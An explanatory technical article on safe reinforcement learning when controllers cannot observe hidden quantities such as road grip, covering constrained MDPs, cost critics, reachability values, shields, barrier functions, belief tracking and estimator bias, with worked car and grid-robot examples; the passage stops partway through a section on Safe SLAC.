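# Safe reinforcement learning under partial observability and changing dynamics: why learned policies can generalise poorly

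## What safe reinforcement learning estimates and what may be hidden from it

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a reward (a number measuring how well it does its task), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or safety-rule violations, and looks for a controller that earns reward while keeping cost below a limit. The usual applications are robotics, driving and medical treatment.

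Most safe reinforcement learning methods rely on a learned estimate of danger, whose accuracy is limited by the information it is based on. For example, a car's speedometer does not measure how slippery the road is, and a glucose monitor does not measure how strongly a patient responds to insulin. When the safety of an action depends on an unmeasured quantity like these, a controller can cause no harm in training and still cause harm in use.

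### Reward, cost and the limit

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the controller takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, these probabilities do not depend on earlier history. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. For a car, the state might include its position, speed and distance to the next obstacle, the actions might be brake, throttle and steering settings, and the reward might be progress along the route.

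A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) and a limit d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and state the problem this way:

maximise J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

E_π is the average over all runs the policy might produce, and the sums run over time steps t. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later events count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a collision now, so the choice of γ also determines how far ahead collisions carry significant weight.

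The constraint limits the average cost across training runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail every time in a rare condition. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01. Leaving discounting aside, the policy may collide in one run out of a hundred, no matter which run that is. A policy that never crashes on dry roads and always crashes on icy ones therefore meets the limit if no more than 1% of the training runs are icy. If the same policy is used where a quarter of the roads are icy, it crashes in a quarter of its runs. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes the guarantees of such training as dependent on the training distribution in this sense.

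A designer can set a stricter requirement, that the cost stay below a threshold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples the torque limit of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once may wreck the motor, and the minimum distance a car must keep from other objects. Such a requirement is hard to meet through learning alone, so engineers often enforce it with a separate check on the controller's actions.

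### Three uses of a safety estimator

Partway through a run, a controller needs a prediction of the harm still to come. A safety estimator is any learned function that provides this prediction. Safety estimators have three common uses.

One is to steer training. A cost critic estimates the cost still to come if the present policy carries on from state s:

V_C(s) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ c_t | s₀ = s ]

Q_C(s,a) forecasts the same quantity for a particular first action. The cost advantage, A_C = Q_C − V_C, is positive when an action is expected to be more dangerous than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs the cost critic with the ordinary reward critic. Training makes actions with a high reward advantage more likely and actions with a high cost advantage less likely.

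The two advantages need an exchange rate, and the Lagrange multiplier λ supplies it. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the combined problem reads

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. At λ = 50, a collision of cost 1 subtracts 50 from the reward. After each round of training, the algorithm updates λ ← λ + α(J_c − d), where α is a small step size, and keeps λ from falling below zero. This raises λ when the policy's cost J_c exceeds its budget d and lowers it when J_c is below d. The multiplier λ sets the overall level of caution, while the critic's forecasts determine in which states the caution applies. If the critic's input is the same in two states, its forecast is the same in both, even if one is much more dangerous.

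Reachability analysis comes from control theory and treats danger differently. It drops the sum of costs and keeps only the worst moment. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start from a failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, and a margin function that is negative inside that set and positive outside it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) write the resulting value as

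Q(z,a) = min( r, max over a′ of Q(z′,a′) )

Here z is a latent state, the internal code that a learned model computes from camera images or other observations, and z′ is the latent state that follows it. The symbol r now means the safety margin at z, not reward. The equation, unrolled over time, gives the lowest margin that will occur if the controller takes action a now and the best possible actions afterwards. A negative value means that even the best possible actions after a cannot prevent failure.

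The states with negative value include the failure states and also those from which failure can no longer be avoided. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill onto the table whatever it does next, even though none have fallen yet. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control, where an action can break no rule when it is taken and still make failure unavoidable. A cost critic can also detect such a state in advance, but it predicts what will happen under the current policy, including that policy's mistakes, while a reachability value reflects what the best policy could still achieve.

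Nobody can compute that value exactly for a complicated system. In one experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the latent state has 544 numbers, far too many for the exact method, so they use reinforcement learning to approximate the value. They also add a discount factor, which makes repeated application of the equation converge to a single answer.

The remaining job comes after training, when the policy is in operation. A safety filter, which many papers call a shield, checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if the estimated danger is too high. In the simplest design that Kim and colleagues describe, the proposed action goes through if Q(z,a) exceeds a threshold ε. Otherwise, a fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q. Another design replaces the learned value with a world model, a learned model that encodes observations into a latent state and predicts how that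 state changes with the actions taken. The filter simulates the proposed actions for a fixed number of steps and switches to a prepared backup plan if the highest probability of failure along the way reaches the threshold. The filter that Kwon and colleagues built for insulin and meal recommendations makes dangerous recommendations less likely but doesn't rule them out. In every version, somebody has to choose the threshold, either by hand or with a method such as conformal prediction, which derives a margin from past errors.

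A filter is a second line of defence only if it has better information than the policy. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution of their equation would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier.

### A car on a road of unknown grip

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that blocks the whole road. The car measures its speed and its distance to the obstacle without error, but it does not measure the road's grip. This is given by the coefficient μ, the maximum braking force as a fraction of the car's weight.

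To stop, the brakes must remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². The greatest braking force is μmg, with g = 9.81 m/s², and over a distance x it removes μmgx. Setting the two equal, the mass cancels and the stopping distance is

x = v² / (2μg)

The car needs about 25 m to stop at μ = 0.8, a reasonable value for good grip, and 68 m at μ = 0.3, which can represent a slippery surface. Both values of μ are illustrative, and the formula omits reaction time, which would lengthen both distances.

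If the obstacle is 40 m ahead, the car on the good road can brake fully and stop with more than 14 m to spare, so it could even wait a moment before braking. On the slippery road it is already too late to stop, and even with full braking the car reaches the obstacle at 12.8 m/s, about 46 km/h. The instruments show 20 m/s and 40 m in both cases.

With the distance to the obstacle as the margin function, the reachability value is that distance minus the stopping distance, or about +14 m on the good road and −28 m on the slippery one. A negative value shows how far past the obstacle the car would travel before stopping. An estimator that receives only speed and distance must return the same value for both roads, so it is wrong on at least one. More training data of the same kind does not help, because the input lacks the quantity that distinguishes the two roads. Training tends to produce an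 average of the two values, weighted by how often each road appears in the data.

Grip determines whether the car can stop in time only when it is between 25 m and 68 m from the obstacle. Farther away, it can stop on either road, and any closer, it can't stop on either. At this speed, the car covers the stretch of about 42 m between those distances in just over two seconds.

Assuming that every road is slippery keeps the car safe as long as no road is worse than μ = 0.3. But a car that can see only 40 m ahead would then have to stay below about 15 m/s (55 km/h) on every road, including dry ones where 25 m/s would be safe. Much of the work on hidden dynamics tries to avoid this level of caution everywhere for a danger that exists only in some places.

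### Partial observability and belief

The car is a case of partial observability because the controller's observations do not determine the full state of the world. The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) defines it by adding two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a set of observations and a rule O(o|s,a), which gives the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s. The true state still obeys the Markov property, but the observations generally do not, so two moments can look identical and have different futures. Earlier events may distinguish them.

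The full response is to maintain a belief, the probability distribution over possible true states given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) Σ_s P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum predicts which states the world may have moved to, and the factor in front gives more weight to those that fit the new observation. A policy that acts on the belief can perform as well without the raw history. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, describe the common method of using this fact to convert the partially observable problem into a fully observable one whose states are beliefs.

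Suppose the car starts with a belief of 90% in the good road and 10% in the slippery one. It brakes gently, at 2 m/s². Both roads allow that, since their limits are μg = 7.8 and 2.9 m/s², so in this simple model the observation is equally probable on either road and the belief does not change. If the car then tries to brake at 5 m/s² and slows at only 2.9, the belief shifts almost entirely to the slippery road. One hard press on the brake can therefore identify the road even when a long history of gentle braking has provided no information. On the slippery road, however, a test made within the last 68 m before the obstacle comes too late for the car to stop. With the obstacle 40 m ahead, a 10% belief in the slippery road means there is one chance in ten that the car can no longer stop. Whether it should brake depends on the limit the designer chose for that risk.

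Exact beliefs are impractical to compute for most realistic systems, so practical controllers use memory instead, typically a recurrent neural network that compresses past observations and actions into an internal state. Jeen and colleagues note that this can in principle deal with every form of partial observability. That may not hold in practice, because the network has to learn what to remember.

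Kim and colleagues distinguish state variables that an engineer writes by hand from a latent state that a world model learns from data. The engineer's list includes grip, so the controller can at least carry uncertainty about it. If the observations never revealed grip, the learned latent state may not represent it. The controller then can't report any uncertainty about grip, and the model can be confident when it is wrong.

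### Four kinds of hidden variable

A hidden variable is any quantity that affects what happens next but that the controller does not observe. Which remedies could work depends on whether and how the variable changes over time, and on who else could observe it.

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) uses the example of a child who steps out from behind a large bus. The child's position is an ordinary part of the state that is temporarily out of sight. It will come into view without any effort by the car, but possibly only when the car can no longer stop. The controller can learn little from past driving about whether a child is behind this particular bus, so it has to act on the possibility.

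The hidden quantity may be a parameter that alters the dynamics but stays fixed for the episode. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, by Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), gave this case its standard form. A parameter θ is drawn at the start of each task, and the transition probabilities become T(s′|s,a,θ). Their examples are bats of different weights, cups with different amounts of liquid, and cars that handle differently. The model is a partially observable process with two helpful restrictions. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once θ is known, and θ does not change until the next task. The controller can therefore accumulate evidence about θ throughout the task, because what it learns in the first seconds remains true to the end. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the controller knows when a new task has begun, which holds for someone who picks up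 a new bat but may not hold for a car that crosses onto a different surface.

The safety version also includes a cost function. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) define a constrained hidden-parameter process in which quantities such as friction change from episode to episode without the controller observing them. They write the average rate of cost as a function of the hidden parameter and limit that function. A limit that applies at each value of the parameter prevents low costs on good roads from offsetting high costs on the icy 1% described above. The road grip in the car example is a hidden parameter of this kind if the surface stays the same throughout the trip.

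A hidden parameter such as road grip can change over time, for example when rain wets the road. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, model changes of terrain and weather with a parameter z that stays constant within each episode and shifts between episodes according to a transition rule p(zⁱ⁺¹|zⁱ). (Their z is the hidden parameter itself, whereas Kim and colleagues use the letter for a latent state.) A controller can then learn how the parameter drifts and predict the next episode's conditions from the last. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) allows the parameter to change during an episode, which is harder for safety because evidence from earlier in the episode can become outdated. If a hard braking test measured the grip correctly on a dry road ten minutes ago and it has since rained,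 a controller that treats the grip as fixed will assign high confidence to the wrong value.

A learner may not observe a variable that was visible to the person whose behaviour it learns from. Many controllers learn from logs of someone else's behaviour because an untrained program could crash a real car. Schulte and Poupart use an example from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which a human driver brakes partly in response to the tail light of the car in front, but the learning program receives only the positions and speeds of the other cars. Braking coincides with danger in the log because the driver braked when the tail light came on. A program that does not observe the light can mistake braking for the cause of the danger, an error known as confounding.

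The tail light is also a currently hidden state, so a single variable can belong to more than one kind. The recorded case differs from the others because the hidden variable influenced the actions in the data. In Jing and Nakahira's model, the recorded action depends on both the visible state and the hidden variable, while the controller in operation can use only the visible state. As a result, the observed odds of what follows an action differ between the recorded data and actual driving, even if the car, the road and the weather are the same.

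## What can be guaranteed when the model is partly known

An engineer who cannot observe a system's state may still be able to list every state it could be in and every possible result of each action. For example, the builders of a warehouse robot with a poor position sensor have the floor plan and know that a wheel may slip, though not how often. A controller with a complete list can avoid harm with certainty, even while still learning.

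### Tracking the set of possible states

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build a safety filter on this idea and call it a shield. It drops the probabilities from the belief and keeps only the set B of states that are still possible. After action a and observation o, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : s′ can follow some s in B after a, and s′ can produce o }

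A set is "winning" if some policy that starts from it is certain to avoid all bad states and, where the task has a goal, reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every set that could come next is also winning. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, show that whether a belief is winning depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. The shield therefore treats a road with a 10% chance of being slippery the same as a road with a 0.01% chance.

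When the only requirement is to avoid bad states, an algorithm can find the winning sets by elimination. It first removes every set that contains a bad state. It then removes every set from which each available action could lead to a set already removed, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove. The remaining sets are winning.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a robot crosses a grid of three rows and three columns. It starts in the middle row of the left column and cannot stop. Each move takes it one column to the right, and it can go up a row, down a row or straight on. In the right column, the top and bottom cells are traps and the middle cell is the exit. The floor of the left column is slippery, so a turn there sometimes fails and the robot goes straight on instead. Turns in the middle column always work, except that a turn into a wall leaves the robot in its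 row. The robot can count its moves, so it knows its column, but it has no sensor that measures its row.

Working backwards, the moves out of the middle column end as follows:

| Row in the middle column | Up | Straight on | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | trap | trap | exit |
| Middle | trap | exit | trap |
| Bottom | exit | trap | trap |

Each row has exactly one safe move, and that move is different in every row. A robot that is certain of its row can always reach the exit, but if it could be in either of two rows, no move is safe in both. In the left column, because a turn may fail, going up leads to the set {top, middle} and going down leads to {middle, bottom}. Both sets are losing, so the shield allows the robot only to go straight on.

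Neither blocked turn could have caused a crash on that move. Suppose that the top cell of the middle column carries a bonus, which shows up only at the end of the run, and that one turn in twenty fails. A policy that goes up and then down collects the bonus and reaches the exit in 19 runs out of 20, and crashes in the other. If the bonus is large enough, ordinary reinforcement learning will settle on this policy.

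A state estimator alone would not prevent the crash. After the upward turn, it would correctly report that the robot is in the top or middle row, but by then no safe move would be left. Carr and colleagues likewise note that an estimator summarises the history, while a shield also computes what can still be avoided. Better sensing would help if the information arrived in time. A light sensor that recognises the top row would show straight after the turn whether it had worked. The set {top, middle} would then split into {top} and {middle}, each with a safe move, so the shield could allow the upward turn.

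### What the model must get right

Carr and colleagues give a guarantee for tasks that consist only of avoiding bad states. If a shield is computed from an approximate model that includes every transition possible in the real system, any policy that uses only the actions the shield allows will avoid the bad states in the real system. This holds even if the model's probabilities and rewards are wrong.

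Errors in the list of transitions can make the shield unsafe or too cautious. If the engineer leaves out the slip in the grid, the upward turn always ends in the top row in the model, so the shield allows it and the robot can crash. If the engineer lists a slip that never happens, the shield blocks a harmless turn. When the robot must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because the only route to the goal in the model could depend on a transition that never happens. The policy must also keep trying all the allowed actions, and even then the theorem puts no limit on how long the robot takes to reach the goal.

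The list of states and the rule linking states to observations have to be right too. For the car with unknown grip, the state must include the grip, and the list must include its worst value. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the starting set is {good road, slippery road}, the shield would make the car brake hard by the time the obstacle is 68 m away, however unlikely the slippery road is. If the car then slows faster than a slippery road permits, the shield removes the slippery road from the set and can release the brake.

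### What the shield did in experiments

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid tasks with between 37 and 5,976 states, in which a robot had to dodge patrols, manage its fuel or cross a field of traps. Computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. Their main results are for REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

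| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts the zeros for a correct model, and the experiments do not test an incorrect one. The gradual phase-out of the shield is more informative because it shows that a policy can learn most, but not all, of the safe behaviour that the shield enforces.

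The shield also often made learning faster. In the trap field, a robot choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the learner saw successful runs from the start. The shield made little difference in a task where the robot must slip past a faster pursuer. A robot moving at random there reached the goal about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it.

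The trap field also shows that an agent with a state estimate but no shield can still choose unsafe moves. In one run, the agent received the exact set of cells it might occupy. It valued a move south at 784 and a move west at 733, although moving south from some of those cells risked a crash. It went south twice and hit a trap. Expected reward is an average over the possible cells, so a gain in most of them can outweigh a crash in a few. Carr and colleagues then gave an unshielded agent the observation, the set of possible cells and the list of actions the shield would allow. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

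This safety can reduce reward. In the fuel task, the shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover that took that risk earned more reward, because the shielded one ran out of time.

### Barrier functions and bounded error

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so nobody can list its states one by one. Control engineers instead use a barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive inside a safe set of states and negative outside it. To keep the system inside this set, the controller limits how fast h can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

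This requires the state x, and the controller may have only a measurement y with some error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume a known bound on the error, which gives a set X(y) of states the system could be in. Their condition is

max over u, min over x in X(y): ḣ(x,u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

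Here u is the control input, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. There must be one input that satisfies the limit for every state in the set. This requirement extends the shield's rule to continuous states.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, with h as the distance to the wall in metres and α(h) = h. The condition then limits its speed in metres per second to its distance in metres. If the sensor reads 2 m and may be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the wall could be 1.8 m away, so the speed limit is 1.8 m/s. The robot slows as it approaches and never hits the wall. This guarantee depends on the 0.2 m error bound being correct. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m, the same rule lets the robot reach the wall at 0.3 m/s.

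The minimum over all possible states is hard to compute for most systems. Dean and colleagues therefore check the condition at the estimated state and subtract a penalty that is proportional to the error bound and grows with the size of the input. They tested this on a simulated Segway whose tilt reading was off by a constant 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the estimates. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run, although the Segway stayed safe. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later ran a version of the method on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

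Two of Dean and colleagues' assumptions matter for hidden dynamics. They assume that a single measurement is enough to recover the whole state, which is false for road grip. They also place no limit on the control input, whereas a car can brake only as hard as the road allows. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited inputs by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and requiring a margin for error throughout, again based on a bound on the estimation error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) also starts from such a bound, but aims to make safety degrade gradually, so that larger errors let the system stray only into a somewhat larger set.

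A fixed bound treats all errors within it alike. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) instead defines the barrier on the belief, so the margin follows the current uncertainty. In the paper's example, a drone must stay on the near side of a wall with 90% probability. If its position has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean must stay at least 1.28σ from the wall. That is 64 cm when σ is 50 cm and 13 cm when σ is 10 cm, so the drone may fly closer when its sensors are better. The 90% applies at each moment, so the chance of hitting the wall at some point in a long flight can exceed 10%.

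Vahs and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that represents every belief as a normal distribution. The filter is exact for linear systems but can be badly wrong for a hidden parameter with a few distinct values. For example, if the car's belief is 90% in grip 0.8 and 10% in grip 0.3, a normal distribution with the same mean (0.75) and standard deviation (0.15) puts the chance of grip at or below 0.3 at about 0.1% instead of 10%. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, represent the belief by sample points, which allows it to have several peaks. They use this method to avoid an unknown number of moving objects and report underwater experiments with a real robot.

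### What no algorithm can compute in general

The 37 states of the trap field can form up to 137 billion sets, and each extra state doubles that number. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all. They use a logic solver to find simple policies that win from some sets, store those sets, and search again for policies that reach a stored set. Any subset of a winning set is also winning, so they need to store only the largest ones. The search may miss some winning sets, which makes the shield more restrictive than necessary but never unsafe.

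*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that deciding whether some policy can stay safe with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so the time any algorithm needs on the worst cases grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the problem. The policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states. These worst cases may be rare in practice. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) observes that a small memory is often enough for the related problem of reaching a goal.

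Allowing a little risk makes the problem harder still. For any finite model, an algorithm can decide whether collisions can be ruled out forever. But finding the highest achievable probability of staying safe over an unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can compute or even approximate it for every problem. With full observation, the same probability can be computed in polynomial time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains the intuition for this kind of undecidability result: there are finitely many states but infinitely many probability distributions over them, and a program may have to search infinitely many plans. A fixed time limit makes the problem computable in principle, because there are then only finitely many histories.

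### Without a list of transitions or an error bound

All these methods require the engineer to know something about the system. Jing and Nakahira point out that existing safety certificates commonly require fully known dynamics and a fully observed state, and that the versions for partly observed systems still assume known dynamics. When the data are confounded, as in the tail-light example, even unlimited logged data may not determine those dynamics.

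Simpler gaps in the data can also break the guarantee. Suppose the engineer of the grid robot builds the list of transitions from a log of 20 turns on the slippery floor. If each turn has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 36% chance that the log contains no failures. In that case, the slip will be missing from the list, and the shield will allow the turn that leads to the trap.

Learning an error bound from data poses a similar difficulty. Dean and colleagues need a bound that holds at every point of the safe set, and they note that machine learning usually analyses the average error instead. In their model of a learned sensor, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples near the current state. Halving that part therefore takes four times as many examples in every region, and a region with no examples has no bound. Statistical margins can allow the bound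 to hold at a chosen rate instead of always, but they require their own assumptions. For a robot that handles soft objects or a car on unfamiliar roads, engineers usually have neither a complete list of transitions nor a bound of this kind, so they train a safety estimator on recorded sensor data and lose the shield's guarantee.

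## Training a safety estimator on incomplete observations

A safety estimator learns from examples that each pair a controller's observation with the cost that followed. Training adjusts the estimator to minimise its average squared error. If the observations leave out a quantity that determines safety, such as road grip, the estimator can fit the data as well as those observations allow and still be wrong on every road.

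### One estimate for two roads

The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, and its policy brakes fully from this point. Suppose 90% of the training episodes take place on dry roads with a grip of 0.8 and 10% on icy roads with a grip of 0.3. The car stops in time on every dry road and crashes on every icy one. If a crash has a cost of 1 and we ignore discounting, the recorded cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 1 in the remaining 10%.

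An estimator that receives only speed and distance has to give one number q for all these episodes. Its mean squared error is 0.9q² + 0.1(1 − q)², which is smallest at q = 0.10. The true risk is 0 or 1, depending on the road, and never 0.10. In general, an estimator without memory learns

V_C(o) = Σ_s w(s|o) V_C(s)

where w(s|o) is the share of training visits to observation o in which the true state was s.

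Suppose the designer has set a limit of 0.15. The estimate of 0.10 meets it, although every icy episode ends in a crash. Further training can make this worse. Because the average cost is below the limit, training lowers the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the policy can then take more dangerous actions to gain reward.

The usual checks, calibration and squared error, don't reveal the problem. The estimator is well calibrated, because one in ten of the situations it rates at 0.10 ends in a crash. Its squared error stays at 0.09 however much data the engineer adds, and it would be the same whether the crashes happened purely by chance or were the certain result of a condition that the sensors miss.

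### The same observation under a different policy

The weights w depend on how the car reached the observation, and therefore on the policy. Most cost critics learn through the Bellman update, which moves the estimate for an observation o and action a towards the cost just recorded plus the discounted estimate for the next observation, c + γQ_C(o′,a′). Averaged over the data, the estimate settles at

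Q_C(o,a) = Σ_s w_π(s|o) [ c(s,a) + γ E( Q_C(o′,a′) | s,a ) ]

The subscript π marks the weights as those of the policy that collected the data.

Suppose one policy approaches at 20 m/s and brakes fully from 60 m. By the 40 m mark, the car has slowed to 9.3 m/s on a dry road but only to 16.8 m/s on an icy one. Under this policy, a reading of 16.8 m/s at 40 m occurs only on ice, and the car will crash because it needs another 48 m to stop. Another policy approaches at a steady 16.8 m/s and starts braking fully at 40 m. The reading is then the same on both roads, and the car crashes only on the icy 10%. For the same observation and action, the correct average is 1 under the first policy and 0.10 under the second.

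Training continually changes the policy, so the correct average changes too. Many algorithms also store old experience and reuse it, which makes them "off-policy". If the stored data contains 100 episodes from each of these two policies, the reading of 16.8 m/s at 40 m occurs 110 times, and 20 of those cases end in a crash. The estimator learns a risk of 0.18, which is wrong for both policies.

The Bellman update can even lose information that was in the observation. Suppose every icy road has a warning sign, visible in a single camera frame 100 m before the obstacle, and the current policy ignores it. An estimator trained on the total cost of each episode would learn that cars passing the sign crash. The Bellman update instead moves the estimate at the sign towards the estimate for the next frame. That frame looks the same on both roads and has an estimate of 0.10, so the estimate at the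 sign also settles near 0.10.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Even with a full view of the state, a neural network's risk estimates contain errors, and a policy that minimises estimated risk tends to select actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten averages about 0.054. If the limit were 0.08, the policy would usually accept an action that exceeds it.

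Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write this effect as

E[ min over a of ( Q_C(s,a) + ε ) ] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s,a)

where ε is an error that averages zero. The Bellman update then passes the low value back to earlier states. If ten actions one step earlier all lead to the situation above, with fresh errors of the same size, their lowest estimate averages about 0.008. The true risk is still 0.10.

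Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two constrained algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared each critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy and found that the critics consistently underestimated cost across environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimates for SAC-Lag, an off-policy method that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

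A reward critic can tolerate such errors more easily. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that it only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate that is too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. The paper therefore trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus k times their standard deviation. If the standard deviation matched the error of 0.03 and k were 2, this would raise the estimate from 0.054 to 0.114, just above the true risk. The higher estimates also mean that fewer policies count as safe.

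Gao and colleagues propose a different correction, called MICE. It stores states in which the controller incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. When the cost estimates exceed the observed costs, MICE shrinks this addition. In their experiments, it significantly reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the comparison methods. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute violations to both biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost. They combine critics that estimate the distribution of costs with a limit on the cost incurred during exploration.

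These corrections address random errors but do little about errors caused by hidden grip. Critics trained on the same speeds and distances would all converge to about 0.10, so their spread would be close to zero and the correction would add almost nothing. MICE would store the crashes on ice, but observations from a dry road at the same speed and distance would be identical, so it would make the car more cautious on both roads.

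### What memory can recover

The designer can give the estimator information beyond the latest observation, such as the internal state of a recurrent network. If that state kept everything relevant from the history, the weights w would become the belief.

This would also remove the dependence on the policy. A given sequence of actions and observations provides the same evidence about the road, however likely the policy was to choose those actions. If the car brakes fully from 60 m and is still moving at 16.8 m/s at the 40 m mark, the road is icy, whereas a steady approach at that speed leaves the probability of ice at 10%. The weights still depend on how common icy roads were in training. The argument assumes that whoever chose the actions in the data saw no more than the estimator does.

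Memory does not help if the car never gathered the evidence. After gentle braking, the correct estimate is still 0.10, but it now reflects real uncertainty.

An option that takes less computation is to stack the last few observations into one input. Jeen and colleagues compared the options on simulated walking and running robots, using controllers that learned from recorded data before they received a task. In one set of tests, the observations were noisy or sometimes missing. In five of six settings, controllers without memory scored less than half as much as one that saw the full state. Compared with using no memory, stacking four observations and actions improved results for two of the robots but worsened them for the third. A gated recurrent unit (a common kind of recurrent network) covering 32 steps did about as well as stacking or better on all three.

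Another experiment tested hidden dynamics. The controllers trained on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then had to control robots with 1.0 and 2.0 times the normal values. Stacking did worse than no memory in five of six settings, while the recurrent network matched or beat the other methods in all six. Two newer kinds of network, transformers and structured state-space models, did worse as memories in a separate test with missing observations. Training collapsed when both halves of the controller used them.

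These experiments measured reward, not cost. A network can retain enough information for the agent to run well without retaining the information that predicts a rare fall. The training data also came from a highly exploratory policy, and Jeen and colleagues warn that collecting such data on a real robot could be expensive or dangerous.

### Safe SLAC

Another way to summarise the history is to infer a latent state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) did this for robots that observe only camera images. Their method, Safe SLAC, adds a safety cost to an earlier algorithm, the stochastic latent actor-critic.

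It begins with a world model that infers a latent state z of 232 numbers from the images and actions so far. For each step, training minimises

−log p(o′|z′) − log p(r|z′) − log p(c|z′) + KL( q(z′|o′,z,a) ‖ p(z′|z,a) )

The first three terms are small when the latent state predicts the image, the reward and the cost well. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the latent state the model infers after seeing the new image close to the one it predicted beforehand. Safe SLAC introduced the cost term, which favours latent states that keep details relevant to safety even if those details occupy few pixels.

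A safety critic then learns Q_C(z,a) from the latent state through the Bellman update. The policy minimises

α log π(a|z) − Q_r(z,a) + λ Q_C(z,a)

The first term keeps the policy from settling on a single action too early, and the other two weigh reward against cost.

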